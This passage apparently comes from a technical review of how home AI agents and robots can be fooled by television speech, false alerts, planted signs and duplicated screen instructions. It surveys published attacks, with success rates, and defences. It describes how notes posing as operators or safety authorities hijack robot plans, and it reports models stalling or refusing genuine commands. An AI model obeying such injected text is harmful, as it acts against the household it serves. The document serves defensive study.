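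Using the lowest score is the same as requiring every check to pass at a common threshold. That rule was the safest in the three-check example but the worst here against fake fingerprints, because the example allowed more refusals. There, the rule could refuse 8.7% of genuine commands. Here it could refuse only 2%, so Biggio and colleagues had to lower the threshold until many fakes passed. Bringing refusals in the example back down to 3% would require each check to refuse only about 1% of genuine commands, and each would then accept more than 10% of spoofs. Requiring every check to pass therefore protects the door only if the family tolerates the extra refusals.

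A simulation study, *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011), found that systems combining traits were still generally more robust than those using a single trait, with exceptions. Checks can also run one after another, with later ones used only when needed. *Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric system under spoofing attacks* found that one fake trait could defeat this arrangement too, but that it could offer a good balance of accuracy, speed and robustness. In a home, a microphone check could settle most cases without turning on the camera.

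### Neural networks that combine sound and video

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, found that ordinary training doesn't ensure that a neural network learns when to distrust an input. Their network named the event in a short video, such as someone playing the cello or chopping wood, by combining features from the sound and a video frame. On unaltered music clips it was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a network using sound alone and 81.7% for one using the picture alone.

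The researchers then made small changes to the inputs, calculated to cause mistakes. When they altered only the sound, the combined network's accuracy fell to 51.9%, well below the 81.7% that the picture-only network would still have scored, since the picture was unchanged.

When an attack altered both the sound and the video, combining them reduced robustness in one of the two collections. On the music clips, the combined network scored 15.4%, slightly above the 11.5% of the picture-only network under attack. On a noisier collection of 27 human activities, the combined network scored 8.1% and the picture-only network scored 18.7%.

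Accuracy depended on how the network combined the two sets of features. Placing them side by side gave the 15.4% on music clips, while adding them together gave only 3.9%. Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between inputs may make a network easier to mislead. Their defence trained the network to keep sound and picture features distinct, and rebuilt incoming features from stored clean examples. When both inputs were altered, it raised accuracy on the music clips to 42.3%, without reducing accuracy on clean ones.

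A normal television programme doesn't contain calculated changes like these, so the percentages don't predict how often a drama would fool a home agent. But they do show that a network can perform well on clean data without learning to ignore a bad input.

### Leaving out the odd reading

If most sensors agree, the agent can discard the one that doesn't. *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (Wild, Radu and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that finds the median score, drops any score too far from it, and averages the rest. With scores of +6, −2 and −2, the median is −2. If the limit is 3, the method drops the +6 and the average becomes −2, so the agent refuses the command.

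Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, trained a neural network to make a similar judgement from features. With three inputs, it works as follows:

1. A separate network extracts features from each input.
2. An "odd-one-out" network compares the features and gives four probabilities, one that each input is inconsistent with the others and one that all three are sound.
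3. Four small networks combine the features. One uses all three inputs, and each of the others leaves out a different input.
4. The system averages the four results, weighted by the probabilities from step 2. If the sound looks inconsistent, the network that leaves out sound gets the most weight.

The team trained the system on clean examples and on examples with one altered input. An ordinary network recognised 30.2% of kitchen actions from video frames, motion and sound, but 0.0% when the researchers attacked any one of the three. With the defence, accuracy was between 16.8 and 22.1% under attack and 31.4% on clean inputs. The defence worked much better for detecting cars from a camera image and two depth maps. An attack on one input cut an ordinary network's average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 93.5% to between 1.6 and 14.3%, while the defended network's stayed between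 85.1 and 89.8%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to how much the inputs overlap. The image and depth maps show the same cars, so a false one stands out, and the odd-one-out network classified at least 93% of cases correctly. Audio and motion data from a kitchen often carry different information, and there the network classified only 66.8% of clean examples correctly. It wrongly flagged an input in about a third of them.

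In a home, throat vibration, lip movement and the microphone recording all track the same speech, so they suit this method. A presence check and a voice match measure different things, so they can give conflicting results even when both are working properly.

The method needs at least three inputs, because a mismatch between two doesn't show which one is wrong. This seriously limits a robot trying to recognise a cup. An agent verifying a command has an easier task, since it can refuse or ask again whenever the inputs disagree.

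Discarding the odd reading also assumes that only a minority of the sensors are fooled. When the presenter passes the lip and gaze checks, the depth camera's reading is the odd one, and an agent that discarded it would lose the only correct evidence. Wild's method fails in the same way, dropping the −2 from readings of +6, +6 and −2. Yang's team tested only attacks on one input at a time and left attacks on several inputs to future work.

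Later research has kept finding weak inputs in combined systems. *MMCert* (2024) cites an attack that undermined a whole driving system through its camera alone, and proposes a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee only covers attackers who change a limited number of elements, such as pixels, in each input, so it would be little help against a television, which can supply the whole voice and face.

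*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) describes a stronger attack that makes sound and picture inconsistent, and reports that training on attacked examples greatly improved robustness. Shared representations, which place images, sound and other inputs on a common scale, haven't removed the problem either. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) tested three models that use them. All three were highly accurate on clean images but did badly on attacked ones, and one failed completely on attacked video.

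*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) found that equally strong attacks did much more damage through some inputs than through others, and that attacks were more effective when they concentrated on the vulnerable inputs. Its proposed training method measures how sensitive the model is to each input and reduces the imbalance. This is a reason to test each of a home agent's sensors separately, since a good average can hide one that is easy to fool.

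### When a sensor is missing

A sensor may be unavailable because its battery has run out, someone has closed the camera shutter, or the owner's necklace is on its charger. Yang's study included networks trained with one input removed, which gives a rough idea of the effect on performance. They recognised 21.9 to 25.6% of kitchen actions, compared with 30.2% for the network with all three inputs. For cars, precision was 90.4 to 93.2%, compared with 93.5%. A system built to work without a sensor can therefore lose little, especially if the remaining sensors record much the same thing. But these networks were trained for a known missing input, while a home agent first has to detect that a sensor is missing.

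The worst way to handle a missing check is to count it as a pass. In the three-check example, the all-three rule would then accept 1% of spoofs instead of 0.1%, and the two-of-three rule would accept 19%. A sensor with a flat battery could therefore raise the acceptance rates as much as a fooled check does.

Counting a missing check as a refusal is safer but less convenient. The all-three rule would refuse everything until the owner fixed the sensor. The two-of-three rule would require both remaining checks to pass. It would accept 1% of spoofs and refuse 5.9% of genuine commands, which is about one refused command a day for this family.

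With likelihood ratios, a missing reading normally leaves the odds unchanged. Two passes and a missing check give odds of about 940 to 1, enough for the lamp but just short of the 1,000 to 1 required for the door. Leaving the odds unchanged is correct only if the sensor is as likely to be missing for a genuine command as for a spoof. If the owner has gone out wearing the necklace and left the television on, the missing necklace reading is evidence of a spoof. If that reading were missing for 5% of genuine commands and 50% of spoofs, its absence would reduce the odds tenfold, to about 94 to 1.

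Adding zero for a missing reading can also turn a refusal into an acceptance. Readings of +3, −2 and −2 total −1, so the agent refuses. If one of the sensors reading −2 stops working, the total becomes +1 and the agent accepts. Someone who wanted the door open would then have a reason to cover the camera. For a risky action, the agent should therefore require certain sensors to be working, whatever the total from the others.

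A system should treat a reading that looks fake differently from a missing one. Wild and colleagues describe an earlier biometric design that, when a liveness check detected a fake, ignored that trait's matching score and relied on the other traits. A home agent that did the same might detect a loudspeaker, discard the microphone evidence and open the door because the camera saw a familiar face. Detecting a loudspeaker is a reason to refuse the command, even if every other check passes.

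Old readings cause a similar problem. Speaker-Sonar keeps a motionless person's last direction for only a limited time, but a faulty sensor could repeat its last result indefinitely. The agent should record the time of each reading and treat expired readings as missing. Otherwise, a camera frozen on an image of the owner looking at the device could keep passing the gaze check all evening.

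## Language models that weigh speech, signs and screens themselves

The fusion rules described so far use the results of separate checks to decide whether to act. In many newer agents, a single language model uses transcripts and camera images to work out both what is happening in the room and what to do.

Designers have good reason to let the model weigh these inputs itself, because a transcript alone can leave out what the user means. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a set of test cases for smart-home agents, includes the command "Play this", spoken while the user points at a device. The transcript can't show which device the user means. The robot in *Audio-Visual Rearrangement* (2026) has to fetch an object and bring it to whoever asked for it. One model chooses the robot's next step using the words, the direction and distance of the voice, the camera images and feedback from earlier actions.

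However, nothing in this arrangement separates information from orders. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of failure in their survey of attacks and defences, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*. In the first, someone tampers with the light, sound or pixels that reach a sensor, so the robot perceives the scene wrongly. In the second, the robot reads a sign correctly but treats its words as a command. Better cameras and speech recognition help only with the first. For example, a robot may perfectly transcribe a television character's line about unlocking the front door, and then unlock the door.

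It can also be hard to find out why the robot acted as it did. A traditional design has separate stages for describing the scene, planning and acting, and an engineer can inspect what passes between them. Liu and colleagues point out that a model that turns images and words directly into movements may not expose those stages.

### A test with household recordings

*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with simpler detectors on 17 filmed household scenes acted out by two researchers. The scenes included speech from a television, text on a screen, people talking to each other and a yoga pose that looked like a fall. The agent should have acted in only three scenes, in which someone gave a clear command or really fell.

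| System | Acted wrongly (of 14) | Acted rightly (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-word, pose and text detectors | 14 | 3 |
| Vision model, images only | 0 | 0 |
| Vision model with transcripts | 4 | 0 |
| Model with sound and vision | 1 | 0 |
| Two models, with a third as judge | 1 | 1 |

The detectors acted on everything, while the models acted on almost nothing. An agent that always refused would have been right in 82% of the scenes, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The vision model had no sound in its first test, which partly explains why it ignored spoken commands. When given transcripts, it still refused them and began to act on scenes it should have ignored. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the transcripts.

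The model with sound and vision mostly asked the user what to do. Its decisions changed in 16 of the 17 scenes when the researchers ran the test five times with different random seeds, so its frequent questions may not reflect sensible caution.

Seventeen scenes are too few to give reliable rates. The researchers also noted what a conventional detector would have done instead of running one, which leaves out its ordinary mistakes. Every language-model set-up missed the same fall, which is still worrying. Zhang and colleagues suggest using radar or a motion sensor to detect a possible fall and a language model to rule out false alarms, but they haven't built that system.

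### False safety alerts

A household robot should stop when someone shouts a warning. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested whether false warnings could exploit this behaviour. In the simulation, a home robot had a task such as fetching a baby's bottle or taking a walking frame to an elderly woman. At each step, a model received a computer-generated picture of the room, the conversation so far, the task and a transcript of nearby speech. It then chose an action from a list that included moving, picking something up, alerting a person and stopping.

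The researchers added short false alerts to the transcript, some ordering a stop and others reporting a danger. They tested four models with seven sets of instructions, one without any defence and six that told the model how to treat what it heard. The table shows how often the robot stopped completely in response to the five most effective alerts.

| Instruction to the model | Average | Range across models |
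|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.6% | 45.0–84.0% |
| Obey only the registered voice | 57.8% | 39.0–94.0% |
| Look for support in the camera image | 30.6% | 10.4–71.0% |
| Be cautious, but don't stop on sound alone | 24.2% | 7.9–45.0% |
| Work through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 12.0–34.0% |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 1.7–30.0% |
| Wait for three consistent alerts in five seconds | 9.1% | 0.0–30.0% |

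The registered-voice rule did little because the models had only a transcript, with no voice to compare with the owner's. Two of the four models even stopped more often with the rule than with no defence. Voice recognition has to take place before transcription.

Asking for visual support worked for three models but raised the rate for the fourth, InternVL3.5, from 45% to 71%, possibly because an ordinary room with a person in it is consistent with many warnings. A model looking for support may take a lack of contradiction as confirmation. Some of the models' written reasoning suggests this. When the researchers repeated one alert and the model cited more than one kind of evidence for stopping, the second kind was the picture in 65 to 91% of cases.

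The camera image did help against some false reports, since those describing a danger the camera would have shown rarely stopped the robot. The most effective false report described a danger that a camera can't see, and the model had no other sensor reading to check it against.

Distrusting all audio reduced the average to 11.7%, but under this rule all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. If a parent shouted that a toddler was behind the robot, it would probably keep reversing. Waiting for three alerts has a similar drawback, because a frightened person may shout only once.

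Fewer stops also didn't always mean that the robot continued its task. When told to distrust audio, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it spent its turn acknowledging the alert. Steinberg and Gal therefore also counted these stalls and needless calls for human help as disruptions. By that measure, 98% of Qwen's trials were disrupted. The alerts accounted for 31.5 percentage points of this, and the rest was Qwen's normal behaviour under the same instruction.

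The problem was worse in longer conversations. Without a defence, Qwen stopped in 28.2% of single decisions but in 87.0% of the attacked turns in four-turn conversations. Its earlier reasoning about safety remained in the conversation, which seems to have made it more likely to stop again.

At least in Qwen, the weakness seems to come more from the model's general tendency to follow instructions than from its safety training. A version of Qwen with much of its safety training removed stopped about as often as the original, at 14.5% compared with 13.8% across all alerts and instructions.

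These percentages come from a simulation and from the alerts that worked best, so they don't predict how often television would stop a real robot. Stopping is usually the safest mistake a robot can make, but one that stops whenever a television character shouts may never deliver the walking frame, and its owner may switch off the feature that lets it hear warnings.

### Two alerts from one source

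Using their six most effective alerts, Steinberg and Gal found that repeating an alert made little difference but adding a different one made the robot stop much more often. Averaged over the four models, the robot stopped 62% of the time after one alert, 57% after the same alert twice and 83% after two different alerts. It stopped 91% of the time after three different alerts, compared with 53% after one alert played three times.

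The models seem to have treated two different alerts as independent evidence, but in the experiment both alerts stood for sounds that one attacker could play through one loudspeaker. The models therefore counted the same evidence twice, much as a fusion rule does when it adds the scores of two checks that always agree. Treating different alerts as independent is often reasonable. If a smoke detector sounds and a neighbour shouts about a fire, each makes the other more believable, because they are unlikely to be wrong at the same moment for the same reason.

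The transcript wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because it didn't record which direction either sound came from. An action film can produce the same variety by accident, with an alarm, a scream and an order to stop within a few seconds.

The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. When two different alerts stopped the robot, 63.0% of the explanations referred to more than one kind of signal, compared with 46.1% when the same alert came twice. Steinberg and Gal also tested whether a second alert worked only because it gave the model another trigger word. An order to stop combined with a reported danger succeeded 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.0% for two orders to stop. With three alerts, the figures were 45.3% and 37.6%. These gaps are modest, and the researchers present corroboration as a hypothesis that fits the data.

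### Labels on the transcript

An obvious remedy is to give the model provenance labels, which are tags that record where each input came from and how far its source was verified. Steinberg and Gal tested these labels by routing speech in three ways. In the first, the owner's words and everyone else's went into the same transcript without labels. In the second, the transcript labeled the owner as verified and the source of the false alert as unknown. In the third, the owner typed instructions, and only the surrounding speech went into the transcript.

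The next table shows how often the robot stopped under each arrangement. The rates are lower than before because they cover all 15 alerts, including the weak ones, and all seven sets of instructions.

| Model | One unlabelled transcript | Labelled transcript | Typed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 6.7% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 11.8% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
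| Qwen3-VL | 12.2% | 14.0% | 3.0% |

Labels more than halved the rate for InternVL3.5, hardly changed it for GPT-5 Nano and slightly raised it for the other two models. A label is one more piece of text in the model's input, and the urgency of the alert can outweigh it. Ordinary software could enforce the label by blocking unverified commands, so that the decision wouldn't depend on the model.

Typed instructions gave the lowest rates for all four models. This would support giving the owner's orders a separate channel only if the false alert was in the audio transcript. The paper's description of the set-up places it there, but its discussion places it in the owner's typed message.

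A label also can't be more accurate than the check that produced it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, found that hidden audio can accompany a real user's speech, so detecting a live speaker doesn't prove that the user said every word the agent recognises.

### Instructions on signs and screens

Written words, from a subtitle to a note on the fridge, raise the same problem.

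In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) measured how much instructions written on signs could change the decisions of models controlling vehicles and drones. They searched for wording and appearance that worked across many views of a scene. In simulation, the signs misled a drone identifying objects in up to 95.5% of attempts, a self-driving system in up to 81.8%, and a drone choosing where to land in up to 72.8%.

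The team then put printed signs in front of a small robotic vehicle. Another vehicle blocked its path, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o wrongly chose to move forward about 4% of the time without a sign, about 88% with a sign on the other vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. InternVL was less susceptible. Its error rate rose from 17% without a sign to 54% with a sign on the other vehicle and 42% with one beside the route. In one example, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk of a collision but then gave the sign as a reason to proceed.

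These results measure carefully prepared attacks. Plainer signs sometimes failed in the same driving system, so an ordinary television caption would probably do less.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) had three models plan how a robot arm should sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. The models worked from photographs of a table with a printed note on it. The notes were simple, and the researchers did not search for the best design. Notes meant to misdirect the robot succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL. A note with a friendly greeting never caused an error.

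Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but those presented as coming from an operator, a control system or a safety authority succeeded in 57 to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the researchers phrased the robot's task.

A more detailed command also made some notes more effective. Notes that replaced the sorting rule never worked when the command only named the right basket. When the command stated the full rule, they worked 38% of the time with Gemini, perhaps because the note then had a rule to replace.

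In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation. The models had read the note correctly and deferred to it, which is the second kind of failure in Liu and colleagues' survey. Qwen's better result doesn't show better judgement, because when it resisted a note, its explanation usually didn't mention it. A larger or more striking note might therefore have more effect.

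### Why filtering is not enough

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences. The first told the model to ignore any instructions in the picture, which cut the attack success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o and 0.3% for Gemini. The second asked the same model, in a separate call, whether the plan followed the original command. With this check, the rates were 4.1% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Gemini. Both defences reduced Qwen's rate to zero. The third detected printed text and painted over it before the model received the picture, and no attack succeeded against it.

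None of the three defences made the robot worse at sorting plastic fruit, but that task doesn't require reading. A robot that fetches medicine has to read the label on the bottle, and the researchers acknowledge that their defences could interfere with tasks like this.

Burbano and colleagues argue against filtering in general, because preventing a robot from reading removes one of the main reasons for giving it a vision-language model. A self-driving car, for example, needs to understand a sign held by a road worker. Authentication doesn't solve the problem in public places either, because a robot can't know in advance who will have something important to tell it. They conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task.

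The people who live in a home form a small, known group, so a smart speaker can accept commands only from them. This makes it easier to decide whose commands to follow in a home than on a street, but household devices still need to read written messages. A family may want its robot to obey only the two parents and still notice a plumber's handwritten warning not to use the sink. The warning is useful even though the plumber has no authority over the robot.

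A household robot could also filter text more selectively. If it recognises the television in its camera images, it could paint over text on the screen and leave medicine labels readable. That would block subtitles and adverts, but not the doctored flyer that made VicOne's robot dog throw a punch.

### Separating useful signs from misleading ones

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model use helpful signs and ignore misleading ones. They classified signs by their effect, because the same words can help or mislead. For example, an instruction to turn right is helpful if the road ahead is closed, but misleading if the sign belongs to a car park.

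Most of the seven tested models detected more than 80% of the text in the pictures, but many then ignored it when making a plan. This kept them from following misleading signs, but it also made them disregard real warnings.

The researchers' framework divides the work into three steps, each with its own call to the model:

1. An observer lists all the text and symbols in the picture, without judging them.
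2. A judge compares the list with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules, and classifies the sign as helpful or misleading.
3. A planner follows the sign if the judge called it helpful, and otherwise follows the user and disregards the sign.

The team then tested the first two steps separately and together. The table shows how often the plans of four of the seven models followed a misleading sign (first figure in each cell) and a helpful one (second figure).

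| Model | No framework | Observer only | Judge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0%, 3.7% | 3.5%, 21.3% | 2.9%, 66.0% | 0.0%, 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5%, 45.3% | 36.0%, 52.0% | 0.4%, 0.1% | 0.7%, 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5%, 9.3% | 29.1%, 28.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 3.3%, 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0%, 3.0% | 4.0%, 1.7% | 2.0%, 1.7% | 0.0%, 38.0% |

Using the observer alone, which makes a model pay attention to signs without judging them, was dangerous. Gemini then followed misleading signs in 36.0% of cases, up from 5.5%. Using the judge alone made Gemini and Claude ignore nearly everything. Using both steps together worked well for every model except DeepSeek-VL, the weakest of the seven at using helpful signs.

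Chang and colleagues also compared the framework with a filter that removed all text it flagged as a possible instruction. On an image-editing task, the filter blocked every sign, whether misleading or helpful. The framework let through 0.7 to 5.3% of the misleading signs, depending on their style, and 81 to 100% of the helpful ones.

Many of the tests differ from household work. In the image-editing task, the helpful signs were copyright notices and requests not to alter the picture. The researchers also used pictures of rooms, but tested only 100 combinations of instruction and sign. For a real robot arm, they describe individual cases but give no success rate. In one, a user asked the arm to put away a toy rabbit that was next to a handwritten warning about wet paint. The unprotected model moved the toy, while the framework alerted the user. In another, words in a nearby artwork made the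 unprotected model refuse a harmless request, but the framework completed it.

The framework needs three model calls instead of one, which adds delay. Its judge is also a language model that reads the suspicious text, so a well-written sign might mislead the judge as well. This could have serious consequences, because the planner sets aside the user's instruction whenever the judge classifies a sign as helpful.

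The main gap for home use is that the judge assesses what a sign means and whether it suits the scene without reliable information about who put it there. A warning in a television drama may be well worded and sensible, so the judge would also need information that the warning is on a screen. The depth and television-recognition checks described earlier could supply this.

### One instruction in two channels

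Words on a screen and words in a transcript can also reinforce each other. *MobileInject* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in AI agents that operate a smartphone for their user. These agents receive each screen as both a picture and a text description that lists the buttons, messages and other elements, so a harmful instruction in an email can reach the model twice.

The researchers placed one such instruction in the text, in the picture or in both. They also repeated it within a single channel to test whether any increase came from repetition alone.

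| Where the instruction appeared | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text, once | 68.8% |
| Text, twice | 72.9% |
| Picture, twice | 27.8% |
| Text and picture, once each | 85.4% |

Using both channels was more effective than repeating the instruction in either one. When the instruction appeared in both, the agent never finished the user's own task. In 30 of the 108 cases in the full test set, the instruction worked only when it appeared in both channels. Wang and colleagues suggest that the picture tied the instruction to what was on the screen, while the text made it easy to act on.

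The comparison with repeated instructions used only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four kinds of task. Each kind had 12 cases, so the gap between 72.9% and 85.4% is about six cases out of 48. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Telling agents to be careful helped little. On one of the most vulnerable agents, the best of five defensive prompts lowered the attack success rate from 83.3% to 70.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

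When a character in a subtitled television drama says to unlock the front door, a home's microphone picks up the line and its camera picks up the same words on the screen. A model that receives both could treat them as agreement between two sensors, although both came from the television. This would be the same error as accepting two false alerts from one loudspeaker.

The phone study gives a reason to test for that risk but doesn't show that the risk exists. Wang and colleagues used a text description of the interface instead of speech. The agent normally relies on that description to find buttons, so it may give it more weight than a household robot would give a transcript of the room. A phone agent also can't separate its two channels, because both describe one screen, whereas a home agent can check whether the voice comes from the direction of the television. If it does, software can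 count the subtitle and the spoken line as one source before the model receives either.

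## Household designs that connect verification to permission to act

Steinberg and Gal found that labeling where a command came from in a language model's input doesn't stop the model from obeying an unverified voice. Even if a home's sensors correctly trace "unlock the front door" to the television, the door stays locked only if software that can refuse the request receives that result. Most existing designs either identify the speaker or restrict the agent's actions, and few connect the two.

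### Sensing in products

Omnisense, a product Amazon announced in September 2025 for its newer Echo devices, uses a wider range of sensors than any single prototype described so far. It draws on a camera, microphones, ultrasound, Wi-Fi radar, an accelerometer and Wi-Fi channel data, which record how people and objects in a room alter a radio signal. Amazon presented Omnisense as a way for its assistant to notice who is in the room and offer timely reminders or other help. These uses involve presence detection and personalisation, but they do not check who gave a command.

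In the sofa example, detecting the owner wouldn't show who spoke. To verify the command, Amazon would have to compare the signals, for instance by matching the owner's lip movements to the recorded voice. Echo speakers without a screen have no camera, so they would need some other comparison.

Google's Look and Talk comes closer, since it checks the face, gaze, lips and voice together, but it uses them to decide whether to listen, not whether the person may unlock a door.

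Research on robots has concentrated on safeguarding their actions. Liu and colleagues collected 61 records of defences for embodied agents, some of which cover several areas. Of these, 46 cover the interface through which the agent acts, only eight cover the user's instructions, and five cover signs and other meaningful things in the surroundings. A safeguard at the point of action can keep a robot arm away from a child's face, but it can't detect that an ordinary request to open the door came from a television.

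### Homebot's member and guest labels

Homebot is an open-source prototype of a home assistant that a family can run on its own equipment. It takes requests by voice or through the messaging services Telegram and Feishu, and passes them all to the same language model and tools (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Homebot*).

Its speaker verification is optional. Software converts part of the spoken request into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, and compares it with samples from each family member. The measure is cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists point in the same direction:

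similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

With a threshold of 0.70, if a request scored 0.78 against the mother's closest sample and 0.61 against the son's, Homebot would label it with the mother's name. If no score reached 0.70, it would label the speaker a guest. Ye and colleagues give no accuracy results and describe no liveness check, so a recording of the mother might also be labeled with her name.

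The label then goes into the information sent with the request, where it can shape the model's answer but doesn't limit what the model can do. Homebot gives the model the definitions of all its registered tools on every request, whoever is speaking. When the model calls a tool, Homebot checks that the tool exists and that the details are in the right format, but the published design includes no check that the speaker is allowed to use it. If a family added a tool for its front door, a guest's request would reach a model that could open the door.

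Ye and colleagues plan to add skills for individual family members. However, a skill in Homebot is a set of written instructions for the model, so the model could ignore a skill that forbade guests to open the door. A small, safer change would be to have the program that already checks the format of each tool call also refuse the door tool whenever the label is "guest".

Homebot normally waits for a wake word, but it listens again without one after asking a question, and it can stay in a continuous conversation until someone says goodbye or a long silence passes. During that time, the next request could come from the television or from someone other than the person who said the wake word, so Homebot would have to check the speaker of each request.

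### A delivery robot that requires three matches

One robot prototype does make an action depend on verification. Yang, Mohammadi Pasikhani and colleagues designed it to hand over a parcel only to the right customer, and described it in *Privacy-preserving Robotic-based Multi-factor Authentication Scheme for Secure Automated Delivery System* (2024). The handover works like this:

1. The customer registers a face and a voice. The company's server keeps embeddings of both and deletes the originals.
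2. For each delivery, the server and the customer's device agree on a long secret key. The server picks six characters from it at random and tells the customer's device, over an encrypted connection, which ones they are.
3. The server loads the key, the chosen positions and the embeddings into the robot before it leaves the depot.
4. At the door, the customer speaks the six characters while the robot records their face and voice.
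5. The robot releases the parcel only if the code, the face and the voice all match.

This design uses decision fusion and requires every check to pass. Before the face and voice checks, a transformer (a type of neural network) processes the image and sound together and reconstructs cleaner versions of both. This step is meant to remove small changes calculated to fool the recognition software.

Yang and colleagues trained the system on recordings of 1,211 people and tested it on 40 others. Under five kinds of calculated attack, the transformer reduced the equal error rate from between 20.2 and 37.7% to between 10.6 and 16.4%. Even the best result would be poor for a lock that relied on biometrics alone. They also ran the system on a small wheeled robot, but they give no error rate for all three checks together and no results for replayed voices or faces on a screen.

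The spoken code is the part most worth adopting in a home. Dialogue in a drama won't contain it, and neither will last week's recording of the owner. Even if the code used only digits, a random guess would have a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The code also works when the owner has a cold or the hall is dark, though anyone who has the customer's device can read it.

A courier's customer can reasonably spend ten seconds reading out a six-character code once a week, but a family that had to do so to turn on a lamp would stop using the assistant. The courier protocol also authorises only one action, whereas a household agent must determine which request the code approves.

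### Comparing a command with the scene

Some research prototypes for cars check whether a command makes sense in the situation, using a camera for evidence of what the car should do. Their designers wanted to stop voice commands that the driver can't hear.

*Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guan, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compared a spoken "go", "stop", "left" or "right" with a picture of a road sign. Neural networks extracted features from the sound and the picture, combined those features and judged whether the command matched the sign. The best version was right about 99% of the time on ordinary pairs. The best accuracy on mismatched pairs, which stood in for attacks, was 89.2%, so roughly one bad command in ten would have passed.

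Two years later, the team replaced the sign with views from two front cameras. In *Trustworthy Sensor Fusion against Inaudible Command Attacks in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2023), they paired 4,000 road scenes with recordings of "go" and "stop". They chose scenes by the car's speed, and people helped match the scenes to commands. "Stop" counted as safe at 15 to 20 km/h and unsafe at 25 km/h or more.

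The researchers compared feature fusion, which they call early fusion, with late fusion, which combines the outputs of separate sound and picture networks. Early fusion reached 92.25% accuracy with one way of processing the sound and 91.5% with another, while late fusion reached 90% and 92%. The differences are small, but late fusion with the second kind of processing had the most trustworthy confidence scores. Its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with almost 6 for early fusion. This matters if a later rule uses the score to decide whether to ask for confirmation.

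Neither system controlled a moving car. The speech and the road scenes also came from separate collections, so the networks had no data on how a real driver's commands relate to the road ahead.

In a home, a similar comparison could catch a request to pick up a cup when there is no cup, or to start a washing machine with its door open. An agent could often read such facts directly from the appliance, which is more reliable than guessing them from a picture. But the comparison doesn't identify who spoke. A request to unlock the front door makes sense on any evening when someone might be coming home, so the character's line would pass. The comparison might also reject an owner's odd but genuine request.

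Household robots shouldn't treat "stop" the way the car does, either. In Guan and colleagues' design, the car refuses the command at speed because braking suddenly on a motorway can cause a crash, but a household robot moves slowly and is usually safest standing still.

### From sound to permission

*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the security of agents that process sound with language models. It follows a sound through four stages, in which the agent captures it, works out its source and authority, combines it with memory and reasoning, and uses a tool or moves. How the work is split between the home and the cloud affects every stage, as does how the model changes when a manufacturer compresses or adapts it for a device.

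The survey expresses the second stage as two functions. The first, *G*, takes the sound *x* and its context *c* and estimates the speaker *ŝ* and the addressee *d̂*. The second, *P*, is the permission policy, which decides whether to allow the requested operation *u*:

(*ŝ*, *d̂*) = *G*(*x*, *c*)

*â* = *P*(*ŝ*, *d̂*, *u*, *c*)

A security failure occurs when *â* is 1, meaning "allow", but the same policy would have given 0 if its inputs had included the true speaker and addressee. In the sofa example, *G* might wrongly identify the owner as the speaker and the assistant as the addressee. Even a flawless policy would then open the door, because owners may open their own doors. Homebot has the opposite problem, since it estimates the speaker but doesn't use the estimate to restrict tools.

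Wang and colleagues found that existing defences each address only part of the problem. Some detect whether speech is addressed to the device, others test whether a voice is authentic, and others separate the user's instructions from untrusted text. Controls on actions have also developed separately, and they rarely take the speaker, the addressee or the speaker's authority as inputs. Their survey calls for this information to stay attached to a request through transcription and every later step. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that each piece of information a robot receives should come with its source, authority and age, and a list of the actions it may influence.

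Memory makes this harder. If the agent stores a line from a television drama as the owner's wish to have the door unlocked at seven each evening, the false instruction will remain after the programme ends. Wang and colleagues describe PPMF, a design for text-based agents that records the origin of each memory separately from the model's summaries and checks it before a risky action. A home agent would need the same protection for routines and preferences.

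Timing also matters, because newer voice systems begin to interpret a sentence before the speaker has finished it. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that the system may carry out. If an owner says "unlock the front door, no, the back door", an agent that commits after the first four words unlocks the wrong door. A pause doesn't show that the request is complete, because the speaker may only be thinking.

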